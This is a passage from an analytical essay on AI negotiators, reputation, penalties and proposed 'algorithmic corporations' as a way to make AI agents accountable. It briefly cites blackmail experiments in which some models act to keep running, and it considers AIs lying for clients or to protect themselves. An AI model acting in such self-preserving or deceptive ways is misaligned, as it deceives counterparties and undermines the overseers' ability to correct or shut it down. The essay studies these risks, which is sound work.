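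Gatta and colleagues find that this kind of leniency makes betrayal more attractive. In their simulations, an agent that keeps its identity and part of its record after cheating can generally gain by cheating in more situations than one that must start from nothing. A developer asks for the same leniency when it announces that it has fixed a dishonest model and keeps the model's name and ratings. The fix may be genuine, but if customers always accept such fixes, the developer has less reason to prevent the next betrayal.

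The model includes no evidence from real markets, and it assumes that cheating damages the agent's reputation immediately. A false diplomatic message, however, may stay hidden for years. If only half of all betrayals were ever discovered, the expected loss in the example would fall from 19 to 9.5.

Gatta and colleagues have in mind online markets where an agent may carry a permanent registration number without anyone knowing who owns it. Their model fits bargaining between governments less well, because a government cannot hide that it owns the AI it sends. But it can discard the negotiator's separate reputation. When a promise turns out to be false, the government can blame the AI, withdraw it and introduce a successor. Governments blame ambassadors too, but an ambassador who expects to lose his career over a lie has a reason to object before he tells it.

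### Whether the AI has anything to lose

Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will respond to penalties, whether or not the agents are conscious. An agent that pursues a goal already changes its plan when a tool fails or an approach becomes too expensive. A fine is another expense, so a competent agent that learns of it should take it into account. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal penalties and watch language models adjust.

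That is some evidence that a model will avoid a bad consequence it knows about during a task. To care about its reputation, an agent must also have goals that extend beyond the present negotiation and that losing its good name would hinder. If the agent is one of Chalmers's threads, and the thread closes when the talks end, its reputation afterwards is of no use to it. The blackmail experiments show at most that some models will act to keep running, and such a model might lie to protect itself as readily as it would tell the truth.

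The same uncertainty affects attempts to reassure the models themselves. Anthropic said it was preserving old weights partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues point out that the policy will not reduce those risks if a model's goals belong to individual instances or conversations, because those end anyway.

A developer's interest is much easier to establish. The developer has customers, employees and market share to lose, and a scandal over one model can damage sales of the rest. This risk might provide some of the resistance that the sceptic found missing. Suppose a government rents its negotiator from a company that sells to many other governments. The company would lose business if its models became known for lying for clients, so it has a reason to build models that refuse to lie and to stop the client from altering them. This protection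 depends on the company's independence from the client, so it disappears if the government holds the weights itself or can compel the company to cooperate.

Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI systems something of their own to lose through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would be legally valid only with a secure digital certificate. Because almost any goal requires money and computing power, the AIs in charge would want to protect the A-corp's assets, and would share the certificate only with AIs whose goals matched their own. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money and close.

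An A-corp could keep its reputation while its AIs are copied, updated and replaced, as a bank keeps its name while its staff change. Nobody has tried one, and the incentives that should hold it together are only predictions. Identity resets also remain possible, since an owner might shut down a disgraced A-corp and open another. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, so that a bad record could follow them to the next one.

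Anyone deceived by an A-corp could claim against its assets without needing to decide whether the AI minded losing them. The Amsterdam bank could have claimed against Hambros in much the same way. That could work well for a supply contract. It would do little to help a state that had pulled back its artillery because of a false message, since no deposit an A-corp could afford would cover the loss.
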